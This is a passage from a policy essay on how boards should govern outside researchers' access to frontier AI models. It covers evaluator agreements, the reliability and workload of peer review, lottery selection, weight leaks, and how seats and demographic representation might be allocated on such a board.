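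For the first stage, OpenAI had offered Apollo "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" (versions of a model saved partway through its training), along with monitoring records and researchers who could provide context. Access to one part of one model's training is hard to reconcile with the plural "models". But OpenAI could choose what to share, since the offer said "selected", and Chen was talking about initial access, which could expand. Without the full agreement, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI broke its terms or Apollo accepted terms that were too vague.

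No neutral body could settle the question either. Apollo could only appeal to the public, as the 2022 board would have had to. Chen's irritation suggests that such publicity does a company some harm. The talks were still under way on December 5, and it wasn't yet clear whether that harm was enough to change the decision.

### The terms against the September letter

Two months before OpenAI's announcement, more than 100 people had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that sets out five conditions for credible embedded evaluation. Rob Reich of Stanford, who helped write the 2022 proposal, was one of them. Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance also signed, in a personal capacity. Transluce's leaders therefore knew the conditions for credible evaluation when they accepted weaker terms for the pilot.

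The letter's first condition is that evaluators be independent. Companies shouldn't own or govern them or have other significant business with them, payment shouldn't depend on the findings, and evaluators should have full editorial control. Transluce does well on this condition, apart from the bar on internal-only models. Goodfire is harder to judge. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down, which could suggest either closeness to OpenAI or independence from it.

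Anthropic's partner Accenture may be the hardest case. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published the same day as the letter, the two companies each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation. Accenture also makes money helping businesses and governments deploy AI. Most people would not picture a firm with that much at stake in the industry, and in a joint plan with the company it evaluates, as an independent critic.

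Signers also wanted several organizations with different expertise, covering a range of risks and free to report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. Both companies chose several organizations, but OpenAI's four initial assessments all concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they are less varied than one might expect from four assessments. Anthropic's group is more mixed, with SecureBio adding expertise in biology.

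Under the transparency condition, evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and evidence, describe their access, and speak to the company's board without the company filtering what they say. Transluce's direct access to the Safety and Security Committee meets the last requirement. Transluce will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Both companies fall short on redactions. The forum would allow them only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. OpenAI can request redaction of "other non-public information", and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. Nothing in the letter would allow a blanket ban on results about internal-only models.

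Of the conditions, protection from retaliation has seen the least visible progress. The signers asked for safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Transluce's announcement mentions neither. Taking no money from OpenAI removes one form of pressure, but OpenAI could still back out of the larger assessment planned for 2027. In September Anthropic conceded that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

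Anthropic and OpenAI differ most clearly on the fifth condition, which is that evaluators should get the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and be able to talk candidly with staff one to one. METR's position at Anthropic seems close to this, but OpenAI's approved lists and case-by-case grants fall short of it.

Even perfect compliance with the letter would not serve the purpose of the board that Reich helped propose, because the letter covers organizations that a company has already invited and gives others no way to apply. Its signers acknowledge this when they call embedded evaluation a complement to broader access for independent researchers.

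### White House influence over who gets new models

In 2026 the US government also appeared to gain a say. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the administration's request. The next day, OpenAI confirmed in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. It planned general release within weeks. According to Axios, which cited The Information, Altman had told staff in a memo that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

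Citing two people familiar with the matter, CNBC reported on July 17 that the administration was now dictating which companies and other entities could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the claim. Anthropic had controlled access to its Mythos cybersecurity model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar program called Daybreak. The partner lists for both programs now reportedly needed government approval. The White House said participation was "voluntary".

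OpenAI's document supports only the weaker version, in which the company shares a list and the government knows who is on it. The government may also approve names behind the scenes, but the document doesn't establish that, and two anonymous sources are weak evidence. Still, the official denial doesn't rule it out, because a company can volunteer for an arrangement in which officials strike names from its list. The companies also had reason to cooperate, because Anthropic had recently revoked access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models over what Axios called a rare directive from the Commerce Department.

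Glasswing and Daybreak choose partners who will use a model, so this is only indirect evidence about access for researchers who want to study one. But researchers who want to study an unreleased model are requesting access to the same restricted systems. If officials do approve the lists, an official who never read the proposal might turn a researcher away even after a review board had recommended the study and the developer had agreed to it.

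## How well reviewers judge requests, and how long it takes

Studies of conference papers and grant proposals suggest that the outcome depends a great deal on who the reviewers are. If the board's advice depended mostly on which three members read a request, a developer would have a good excuse for overruling it. Review also tends to take months, which is a long time in AI.

### What reviewers have to weigh

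Under the 2022 proposal, reviewers would judge a request on its scientific merit, its importance and its ethics statement, and could negotiate over the form of access. Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune an unreleased model to find out how easily its safeguards can be removed. Three reviewers could agree that the method is sound but disagree on the other points. One might think that studies of older models have already answered the question. Another might worry that the paper would teach criminals the technique. The third might want the developer to run the training itself and report the results, without giving the researcher access to the model.

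Even reviewers who agreed on every criterion could recommend different things, because Liang and colleagues don't explain how to weigh one criterion against another, such as whether an excellent study can make up for a serious risk. Conference reviewers can average their scores, but a board can't average one recommendation for API access and another for hosted weights. A board could avoid some of this disagreement by setting a limit on risk that applies however good the study is, and then looking for the least access that would still answer the research question. That would still take judgment, since researchers may not know how much access they need until they see their first results.

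### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Liang and colleagues cited Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) as experience to build on. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year. A Stanford AI institute chose grant proposals on merit but didn't release the money until the researchers had completed the ESR. The researchers wrote a short statement describing the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. At least two faculty panelists read each statement, one from roughly the same field as the researchers and one with a different perspective.

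Each panelist wrote comments for the researchers and gave a private concern score from 1 to 5. The chairs used the scores to choose proposals for the whole panel to discuss. The panel then either recommended funding or asked the researchers for a response. The institute kept the final decision, as the developer would under the 2022 proposal.

The ESR handled 41 proposals that year. It sent back all six large ones and 10 of the 35 small "seed" grants, or 29%, and eventually supported every project. One team wanted to sense stress in people at work. The panelists asked what would stop employers or repressive governments from using the technology for surveillance. The team's reply covered data protection but not what would happen once somebody commercialized the system. In the end, the team promised to explain the privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project.

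In 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panelists raised risks that the researchers had missed. In a survey, 58% of responses said the ESR had influenced the project's design, and every respondent was willing to go through it again. But only four of the 16 people interviewed could name a concrete change, though six others were at an early stage and expected some effect. The true effect may be smaller than these results suggest, because researchers from 12 of the 35 projects didn't answer the survey and a few participants had applied for the grants partly because of the ethics review.

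The ESR is decent evidence that a panel can improve a project before it starts, as the 2022 board would try to do when it negotiated over access. It is much weaker evidence that a panel can choose well between projects. The institute had already judged the proposals' merit, the ESR turned nobody down, and Bernstein and colleagues report no test in which a second panel read the same proposals.

### When two committees judge the same paper

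The machine learning conference NeurIPS has run that kind of test twice, each time giving about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that in 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. In 2021 they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23%, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

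If two committees each accepted a fraction *p* of the papers at random, they would disagree on 2*p*(1 − *p*) of them. This would be 37.5% for 2014 and 35.1% for 2021, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by a huge margin. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Some of these papers could reasonably have gone either way. When Beygelzimer and colleagues excluded cases that a committee marked as borderline, disagreement in 2021 fell to 16%.

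Liang and three others ran the 2021 experiment and first published its results five months before the board proposal. So it's a little surprising that the proposal presents reviewing as an established way to get better outcomes and doesn't mention how much reviewers disagree.

To explain the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence modeled each score as the sum of a quality that all reviewers see, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they removed the harshness or generosity, the shared quality and the personal opinion contributed about equally to the variation in scores, so correcting for strict reviewers wouldn't eliminate the disagreement.

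Discussion doesn't seem to fix the disagreement between committees either. In 2021 the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. For 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions. A unanimous panel on the access board could look much more certain than it should.

Grant proposals are a closer comparison, because reviewers have to judge work that nobody has done yet. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, used nearly 135,000 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They estimated the reliability of a single review, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. If *r* is the reliability of one review, the average of *k* independent reviews has a reliability of

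*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

For a panel of three, this gives a reliability of 0.40 to 0.55, so about half of the variation in the panel's average scores would come from something other than the requests. Three of the funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability.

These figures don't translate directly into an error rate for an access board. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of its papers, whereas a board might approve most requests, and two panels that approve nearly everything will nearly always agree. Requests may also differ from one another more than conference papers do. Any sensible reviewers would probably let a linguist prompt a public model and refuse an anonymous applicant who wanted the weights of an unreleased one. Panels would be least reliable on the requests between these extremes, where review is most needed.

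Judgments of risk may be especially inconsistent. NeurIPS reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review. In 2021, two sets of committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One set flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Chance would have produced less than one such overlap, so the flags weren't entirely random. Reviewers were unsure what to flag, and a board that asked about risk in every case would probably do better. Still, a dangerous request could easily get through because the one person who would have worried about it was on another panel.

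Reviewers can agree more without judging better. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees that chose papers by their number of references would agree perfectly but choose badly. An access board could likewise become very consistent by always siding with the developer.

### Reviewing thousands of requests

OpenAI's academic program shows how many people might apply. Its first wave drew more than 13,000 applications, according to *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), a notice the University of Oklahoma sent its staff in August. If each application got three reviews, a 12-person board would have to complete 39,000 reviews, or 3,250 per member. At half an hour per review, which seems quick even for a proposal of two or three pages, each member would need 1,625 hours, or about ten months of full-time work.

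The program offers ordinary use of ChatGPT, and requests for deep access would be far fewer. Suppose 200 researchers a year asked one developer for such access, and each request received three reviews that took three hours each. A board of 12 would write 600 reviews, an average of 50 per member, which would take each member nearly four weeks of full-time work. That may be manageable for paid members.

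The average can be misleading because every panel includes a reviewer from the developer. If one employee did all of the developer's reviews, that person would write 200, while the other 11 members would write about 36 each. The developer could slow the whole board down by giving the job to somebody busy, without publicly rejecting a recommendation.

The calendar time a review takes also matters. In 2021, NeurIPS took four months from submissions to decisions, even with more than 8,000 reviewers. That is slow for AI research, because open-weight models can catch up on some hacking tasks in about that time, as GLM-5.2 did. If a board took that long to approve a study of a new model's hacking skills, anyone might be able to download a similar model by then.

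### More reviewers, fast tracks and lotteries

A larger pool of reviewers would spread the work, and it needn't make decisions more arbitrary. NeurIPS submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments with no obvious change in how much reviewers disagreed. For ethics review, Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) recommends a more limited approach, recruiting outside reviewers only for projects that need their particular expertise. But Hesselberg and colleagues found that subject experts disagreed slightly more than general panel members, so expertise may improve the advice without making it more consistent.

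Putting more reviewers on each request takes a lot of time for little improvement. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, simulated this for ICLR, another large machine learning conference. Increasing reviews per paper from about 3.1 to 3.9 would take about 50 more working years of reviewing. The share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance, by the simulation's measure of quality, would rise only from 58.5% to 60.8%.

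Fast tracks look more promising. One trained person could approve ordinary prompting of a public model within days and leave the full panel to consider fine-tuning, internal access and unreleased models. The ESR worked somewhat like this, since 71% of its seed grants needed no second round. Whoever sorts the requests should rely on facts such as the form of access, because the NeurIPS flags suggest that people are unreliable judges of which projects are risky. Sending every project with some potential for misuse to the full panel wouldn't save much work, because Stanford HAI reports that its reviews found a risk of deliberate misuse in 61% of its projects.

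AI could do some of the reading too. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models made more consistent decisions about papers than human committees did. Language models could help check whether a request is complete, but a board could hardly let a developer's own model decide who may study it.

A lottery is useful when there are more acceptable requests than places. Applicants only had to be eligible to enter OpenAI's draw, but research funders usually check quality too. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a two-step version in which reviewers remove the weak proposals without ranking the strong ones, and the funder then draws from those that remain until the money runs out. New Zealand's Health Research Council introduced such a scheme in 2013.

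Reviewers seem to be better at identifying weak applications than at choosing among strong ones, which supports using a draw among applicants who pass review. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of grant reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. For an access board, a draw would also keep the developer from choosing among applicants who had already passed.

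Review can still be slow when a funder uses a lottery. The British Academy has used one for its small research grants since 2022 and will continue until 2028, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Under its *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2025-2026* (2025), applications close on November 5 and results are due by April 15, more than five months later.

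The risk check has to come before any lottery, because random selection can't make a dangerous request safe. When access isn't scarce, there is no reason to hold a lottery. The Swiss National Science Foundation used random selection only for applications close to the funding line. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports 8 such applications out of 134. A board might do the same for deep access, where staff time limits how many studies a developer can support. It could approve the clearly strong requests, reject the unsafe and weak ones, and draw lots among the rest for the remaining places.

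### What happens after approval

Careful selection of applicants can't protect a model once the board has let them put its weights on their own computers. In the best-known example, Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced a set of language models for researchers in February 2023. Meta would decide case by case which applicants from universities, government, civil society and industry could have the models under a noncommercial license. Within days, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, as CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported. Meta responded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended its release strategy.

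In June 2023 two US senators complained in a letter to Meta's chief executive that the company's vetting of requests for LLaMA appeared to have been minimal (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They asked how many people Meta had approved and by what criteria. LLaMA is weak by the standards of 2026, but the same thing could happen with a much stronger model.

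Better vetting would have been of limited help, because one leak is enough to expose the weights and each additional researcher adds risk. If each approved researcher had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, deliberately or through a stolen password, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with 100 researchers and 63% with 1,000.

The senators also asked whether Meta had considered an API or a restricted environment on its own machines. Either would have avoided this risk by keeping the weights at Meta, as would having Meta's staff run the tests. Of these options, the restricted environment gives researchers the most freedom, and Liang and colleagues note that it also lets them use the developer's computers. Training data carries the same risk, since anyone who receives a copy can pass it on, and letting researchers search the data on the developer's servers avoids it.

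## Which stakeholder groups get seats

If two panels can read the same request and disagree, the choice of members will often determine which research goes ahead. The 2022 proposal did not specify how many seats each group should get. Bodies in other fields have had to set numbers, and people have found ways around most of their rules.

### What each group knows and wants

Developers know what a form of access would cost, whether a test is feasible and what their own staff have already found. A seat would give them free research and some credibility, and they would be tempted to favor studies that improve their products over studies that embarrass them. They also compete with each other, so a Google employee who reviewed a request to study an OpenAI model might learn something confidential or welcome a damaging study. But the main reason to limit their seats is that all developers gain if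 outside scrutiny stays mild and costs them little.

Academic researchers can tell whether a study would answer its question and whether somebody has already answered it. They would also submit many of the requests, so their conflict of interest is about as direct as the developers'. A professor on the board may want access to the same model next year, may be racing the applicant to publish, or may have trained the applicant. Professors can step aside in such cases, but they would still have a general interest in generous access, since they gain from it and bear little of the harm if something goes wrong. An academic majority could therefore be as one-sided as a developer majority. It could even favor the developers, if the professors hoped to get free computing time from them.

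Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, know how to test frontier models and which kinds of access matter. But they want access themselves and may be reluctant to share it with newcomers. They also need to stay on good terms with developers, who can decline to invite them back.

Civil society groups, such as digital rights organizations, know about harms that developers have little commercial reason to look for. Because the research can give them evidence for their campaigns, they might favor studies likely to support what they already believe. Workers and users see how products fail in daily use. For example, an artist found Midjourney copying protected work. They might steer limited research access toward the problems of their own trade. Finding someone to represent them is a harder problem, because chatbot users have no equivalent of the union that can represent translators.

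Government officials sometimes have knowledge that no one else does. For example, Anderljung and colleagues point out that only a few government bodies may have the expertise to judge biological weapons risks. But a seat would also give officials early knowledge of powerful models, and they could use the seat to block a study that embarrassed the government. If the White House already approves lists of partners, as CNBC's sources claimed, other members may find it hard to treat an official as just one of twelve members.

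Security and biology experts outside government can judge how a criminal might use a result. They probably err toward refusal, because people blame them for a study that helps an attacker, while hardly anyone notices a useful study they stopped. Some also consult for developers. Lay members are useful because they have no special knowledge and little to gain. They can judge whether an explanation would satisfy an ordinary person, though they may defer to whoever sounds most confident.

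### Limits on a group's share

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organizations that write technical standards. Its *Essential Requirements* have committees sort their members into interest categories, such as producers, users and people with a general interest. Under its traditional test, no category may have more than one-third of the members on a committee that writes safety standards, or a majority on any other committee. This prevents manufacturers from simply outnumbering their customers. But no category has a minimum, and a committee that fails the test has to look for more members but doesn't have to stop work.

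The easiest way around the limit is to choose a convenient category. A consultant who earns a living from manufacturers could register under "general interest" unless the committee's rules forbid it. Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021), in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations*, found that standards bodies have no generally accepted definition of balance and that their practices sometimes differ dramatically. No one could judge an access board's claim to be balanced unless it published its categories and the number of members in each.

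The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which sets rules for certifying responsibly managed forests, has a stricter system. Each member belongs to an economic, social or environmental chamber. Under the FSC's *Statutes*, each chamber has "one third of the voting power" in the general assembly, however many members it has, so timber companies that recruit more timber companies only dilute their own votes. Each chamber also gets four of the 12 seats on the board of directors, two for the global North and two for the South.

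The FSC also prevents individual members from outvoting organizations, however many join. Each chamber has a northern and a southern half with equal voting power, and individuals together can hold at most 10% of the votes in each half, or about 1.7% of the assembly's votes.

The FSC has no separate chamber for academics. It places an economist who studies the timber trade with the companies and an ecologist with the environmental groups. An access board could sort academics in a similar way, because a professor who studies how AI affects wages has much less at stake than one who hopes to get the weights of the next model.

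A company could try to get around equal chambers by funding a friendly nonprofit that joins the social chamber. The FSC makes this harder by asking organizations about their funding when they apply and by letting any two members challenge an application. Its 2014 rules also put consultants in the same chamber as the companies they work for. The Forest Stewardship Council's *Statuts* (2026), as amended in October 2025, adds a test of the consultant's main interest. That may make it easier for a timber consultant to argue for a place in another chamber, although the board must now have a protocol for assigning members.

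Giving stakeholder chambers equal voting power doesn't end complaints about industry power. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* relays criticism that the wood industry organizes to veto the Forest Stewardship Council's most important rule changes, which it can do with a third of the votes.

A group's share also depends on how many groups there are. The FSC's Canadian branch has a fourth chamber, for Aboriginal Peoples, and gives each chamber two of its eight board seats, according to Working Forest's *FSC Canada Welcomes Lorraine Rekmans and Nature Quebec to the Board*. Companies there have a quarter of the seats instead of a third. But developers could gain allies without exceeding their own seat limit if they persuaded an access board to recognize cloud providers and AI startups as separate groups.

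### Guaranteed outsiders

American institutional review boards (IRBs) approve research on human subjects, often for the university or hospital that wants to do it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020), an IRB must have at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist, and someone "who is not otherwise affiliated with the institution" and has no immediate family there. This prevents a board made up entirely of colleagues, but it doesn't limit the number of insiders, and one person can count as both the nonscientist and the outsider.

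The categories are also loosely defined. Isidor (2003), in *IRB members should be knowledgeable, diverse*, noted that the regulations don't define "scientific" or "nonscientific". Guidance from the US health department (HHS) tells institutions to consider a member's training, background and occupation. The membership rule doesn't mention past jobs or donations, so an institution might give the outsider's seat to a former colleague or the head of a charity it supports.

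Two other parts of the IRB rule would be more useful to an access board. The first bars members with a conflicting interest in a project from taking part in its review, except to answer the board's questions. This would keep professors from reviewing requests by their own students and rivals. Applied strictly, it would also bar a developer from reviewing requests to study its own model, although the 2022 proposal requires developers to review them. The second lets IRBs invite specialists who advise but don't vote. An access board that sees three biology requests a year could invite a biologist each time instead of giving one a permanent seat.

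### A quota for insiders

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American public companies. Congress created it in 2002, after Enron's auditors failed to report years of fraud. *Commission rules and enforcement*, in the U.S. Code, gives the board five members and requires that "two members, and only 2 members" be current or former certified public accountants. The quota guarantees that somebody on the board knows auditing and prevents accountants from forming a majority. Because former accountants count, an accountant can't get around the limit by resigning just before appointment. An accountant can chair the board only after at least five years out of practice.

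The PCAOB also has the strictest financial conflict-of-interest rule of these bodies. Members work full time, can't have another employer, and can't take payments from audit firms except fixed retirement pay. An access board would find this hard to copy, because its academic members would keep their university jobs. If it banned only payments to members, a developer could give the money to a professor's laboratory instead. The board would also have to ban grants, free computing and gifts to a member's employer, or at least publish them.

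Even so, the quota limits members by qualification rather than point of view, so a lawyer who had spent decades defending audit firms wouldn't count toward it. A career auditor can also lead the board after waiting long enough. Ho (2026), in *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*, reports that the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, retired in 2019 after 40 years at the accounting firm EY. His appointment met the five-year condition and isn't evidence of bias. But five years would be too long a gap for an access board, because someone who left an AI company in 2021 would know little about how it runs its models in 2026. One or two years seems more sensible.

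The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) doesn't reserve seats for the investors it exists to protect, but hears their views through a separate advisory group (PCAOB, 2026). An access board could set up a similar group for users and workers. This would let it consult far more of them than it could seat, but the board could ignore an advisory group more easily than one of its own members.

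### Who appoints the members

The simplest method is for the developer to choose the members. Google did this for its outside council on AI ethics, announced on March 26, 2019, in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). The council had eight members and was to meet four times that year, according to *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019).

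One member of Google's AI ethics council was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A protest letter called her views anti-immigrant and "anti-LGBTQ". MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019) reported that almost a thousand people, including Google staff and academics, had signed it by April 1. ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* later put the number above 2,300. Alessandro Acquisti, an academic, resigned, saying the council wasn't the "right forum". Mobile World Live reported objections to another member, who came from a drone company with links to the US military. On April 4, nine days after announcing the council, Google ended it because it "can't function as we wanted".

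The protest letter's central argument was that by appointing James, Google "elevates and endorses her views". Any developer that picks a board itself faces this problem, because a representative board needs members who disagree with one another, and whoever appoints them has to answer for all of them. If conservative organizations had chosen James for a seat reserved for them, Google could have said that the choice wasn't its own, though many of the signers would probably have objected anyway. The council was also meant to discuss broad ethical questions, where a member's politics matter more than they would in a dispute over access to token probabilities. How quickly Google closed the council is more worrying for an access board, because a company that controls a board alone may close it after an unwelcome recommendation.

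A neutral body, if one exists, could appoint members instead. The US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), chooses the members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The SEC isn't an audit firm, but it is subject to political influence. Ho reports that the SEC's chair pushed out the PCAOB's previous chair in July 2025, and that two more members were to leave before their terms ended, one of them about 21 months early. Observers expected a sharp change of direction. Most of the board changed within a year, even though the statute gives members five-year terms and lets the SEC remove them only for good cause.

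A university would be less exposed to elections, but it tends to know other academics best. Stanford HAI's *CRFM Names Advisory Board for the Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) announced a board of five, chosen by the Stanford center that had published the 2022 proposal. Four were professors, one of them at Stanford, and the chair ran a nonprofit. No developer had a seat, which makes sense for an index that grades developers. If the same five people ran an access board, the four professors would belong to the group most likely to apply for access.

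Each group could choose its own members, who would then have the best claim to speak for it. The FSC comes fairly close to this. Every seat belongs to one half of a chamber, though the whole membership votes on all of them. An access board should copy the FSC's rule that a director who moves to an organization in another half-chamber has to resign. AI researchers often move between universities and companies, and under this rule a professor who joined Anthropic would lose the academic seat.

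Self-appointment works only for groups that have some organization. The FSC, for example, has more than 1,000 members, who pay dues and vote. The few leading developers could easily agree on their representatives, but the users of their products have no association to hold an election. In a small or poorly funded group, one well-funded organization could also end up choosing the group's representatives.

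An open call can recruit people without going through organized groups. BigCode, a project to build AI models that write code, invited any professional researcher with time to spare. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) reports 675 participants from 62 countries, a third of them in the United States. But employees of the two companies that paid for the project, ServiceNow and Hugging Face, led the steering committee, which made the final decision when working groups couldn't agree. An open call also favors people whose employers let them volunteer, and somebody still has to choose among the volunteers.

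A mix of appointment methods looks best for an access board. Developers would name their own members, and academic and civil society associations would name theirs. A neutral body would fill the remaining seats from an open call and check every member's funding, including the academics'. No developer could remove a member it had not named.

### Twelve seats under each rule

The rules give very different results for a 12-seat access board. ANSI's limits would allow four developers if access counts as a safety matter and six if it doesn't. An IRB run by a developer could have 11 of the company's employees and one outside lay person. The PCAOB's two seats out of five would scale to 4.8 of 12, rounded down to four, and none could go to a current employee. The FSC's system would require new chambers, perhaps for commercial, research and public interests.

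| Rule | A board it would allow | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ANSI, safety standards | 4 developers, 4 academics, 4 evaluators | No seats for the public |
| ANSI, other standards | 6 developers, 6 others | Developers need one ally for a majority |
| IRB | 11 developer employees, 1 outside lay member | Insiders decide everything |
| PCAOB | 4 former developer employees, 8 others | No guaranteed seats for other groups |
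| FSC | 4 commercial, 4 research, 4 public | Friendly nonprofits could take public seats |

If all four evaluators on the first board in the table had contracts with developers, two-thirds of its members would have reason to keep developers happy. The FSC would avoid this because it bars certification bodies, government-controlled bodies and trade associations from its board. However, treating evaluators like certifiers would deprive a review board of much of its practical knowledge. Excluding only evaluators who take developers' money would be a reasonable compromise. Transluce might then qualify because it accepts no payment for its OpenAI pilot, while Accenture would not because it has a joint investment plan with Anthropic.

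None of these rules counts applicants as an interest group, but an access board should. One workable board of 12 would have three developers, three academics, one evaluator without developer funding, two people from civil society, one representative of workers or users, one security expert and one lay member. Developers would have a quarter of the seats, and the groups most likely to apply would have a third. Biologists and government officials could advise when a request called for them. A single lay member may find it hard to disagree with 11 specialists, so there is a case for replacing one academic with a second lay member.

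A balanced board can still produce unbalanced panels. Suppose a 12-member board includes four developers, each from a different company. The developer whose model is under study sits on the panel of three, as in the 2022 proposal, and the chairs pick the other two reviewers at random from the remaining 11 members. The chance that neither is a developer is 8/11 × 7/10, or 51%, so developers would have a majority on nearly half of the panels. With three developers on the board, this would still happen on about 35% of panels. Rival companies won't always side with one another, but the board could avoid the problem by allowing only one developer on each panel.

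## Which demographic groups are represented

A board that balances developers, academics and civil society could still consist entirely of middle-aged American men. Liang and colleagues wanted "broad representation across institutions and demographic groups", but they didn't say which groups or in what proportions. They also wanted the board to represent "the broader community", which could mean several very different sets of people.

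They wanted diversity mainly among the researchers who study the models, because people from different cultures, language communities and demographic groups notice different problems. The same is probably true of reviewers. Outside researchers have found that some safeguards are weaker in less widely used languages, and a board of English speakers could easily rate a request to test safeguards in Amharic as unimportant.

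### Whom the board should mirror

The board's membership could match the demographics of people who study AI. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, surveyed people who audit AI systems or do related work. Of the 152 respondents, 90 were in the United States, 18 in the European Union and 16 in Britain. The survey included one auditor each from Africa, Asia and South America. A 12-seat board in these proportions would have seven members from the United States and none from those three continents. The survey probably overstates the American share, because the team worked in the United States and recruited in English. But any board that mirrors researchers will also underrepresent people who have been kept out of research.

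A board whose members mirrored the model's users would represent more of the world. Longpre and colleagues doubted that developers' own safety teams were diverse enough to represent their users. But the developer has the best data on who those users are, so the board would depend on the developer to determine its mix of members. The right mix would also differ between models and change whenever a product became popular in a new country.

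The people a system affects may never use it. Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe an investigation by the news organization ProPublica into software that scored defendants' risk of committing another crime. The software wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. These mistakes harmed defendants even though they weren't the software's users.

For a general-purpose model, the people affected depend on the research request. One study could affect job applicants, while the privacy study described earlier could affect anyone whose email address ended up in the training data. A board representing everyone a model might affect would have to represent nearly all of humanity. If the 12 seats were allocated by population, Asia would get seven, Africa two, and Europe, Latin America and North America one each.

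A country's population is the easiest for a board to mirror because there is a census. A twelve-member board that mirrored the United States would have six women and six men. Seven members would be non-Hispanic white, two Hispanic, two Black and one Asian. The board would look diverse to Americans but could leave out everyone who lives elsewhere. That is harder to defend for an access board than for a national legislature, whose laws mostly bind people at home, because people all over the world use the same few models.

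The people affected by a model seem to have the best claim to representation on the board, because outsiders want access in large part to find harm to them. But nobody can identify these people until a request arrives, which is a reason to give the permanent board a broad mix of members and bring in others for particular requests.

### Sharing traits and serving interests

*The Concept of Representation* (1967), by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, distinguishes four meanings of "representation", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*. In descriptive representation, the representative resembles the people represented, and the test is how accurate the resemblance is. In substantive representation, the representative acts for them, and the test is whether the results serve their interests. The other two concern how someone gets and keeps the position,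 and what that person symbolizes.

A board member who grew up speaking Amharic might vote against a study of a model's safeguards in Amharic, while a Norwegian linguist who has worked in Ethiopia might argue for it. The linguist might then better represent Amharic speakers' interests (substantive representation), even though the first member is closer to them in background (descriptive representation).

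There is some evidence that people from a demographic group who serve on a public body may not see themselves as acting for that group. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), the political theorist Mansbridge describes research on New Hampshire's legislature in the 1970s. It had more women than any other state legislature, but most of them didn't see themselves as acting for women. The job paid $200 a year and attracted many older homemakers who had little interest in a political career.

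Mansbridge still thinks descriptive representation is worth some drawbacks under certain conditions, such as when distrust has damaged communication between groups. She cites data showing that Black Americans were more likely to contact their representative in Congress if the representative was Black. A similar study of women found no such effect, so the benefit depends on the group.

Another condition is that a group's interests are "uncrystallized", meaning the issue is too new for parties and candidates to have taken clear positions. In 1993 Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black US senator, noticed an amendment to renew a design patent featuring the Confederate flag, and she persuaded enough senators to change their votes to defeat it. She had probably never mentioned the issue in her campaign, and no voter could have told her in advance what to do about it, so she relied on her experience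 as a Black American.

Mansbridge's remaining conditions are a history of treating a group as unfit to rule, and little belief within the group that the institution is legitimate. In these cases, members of the group do some good just by holding office, even if they vote as others would.

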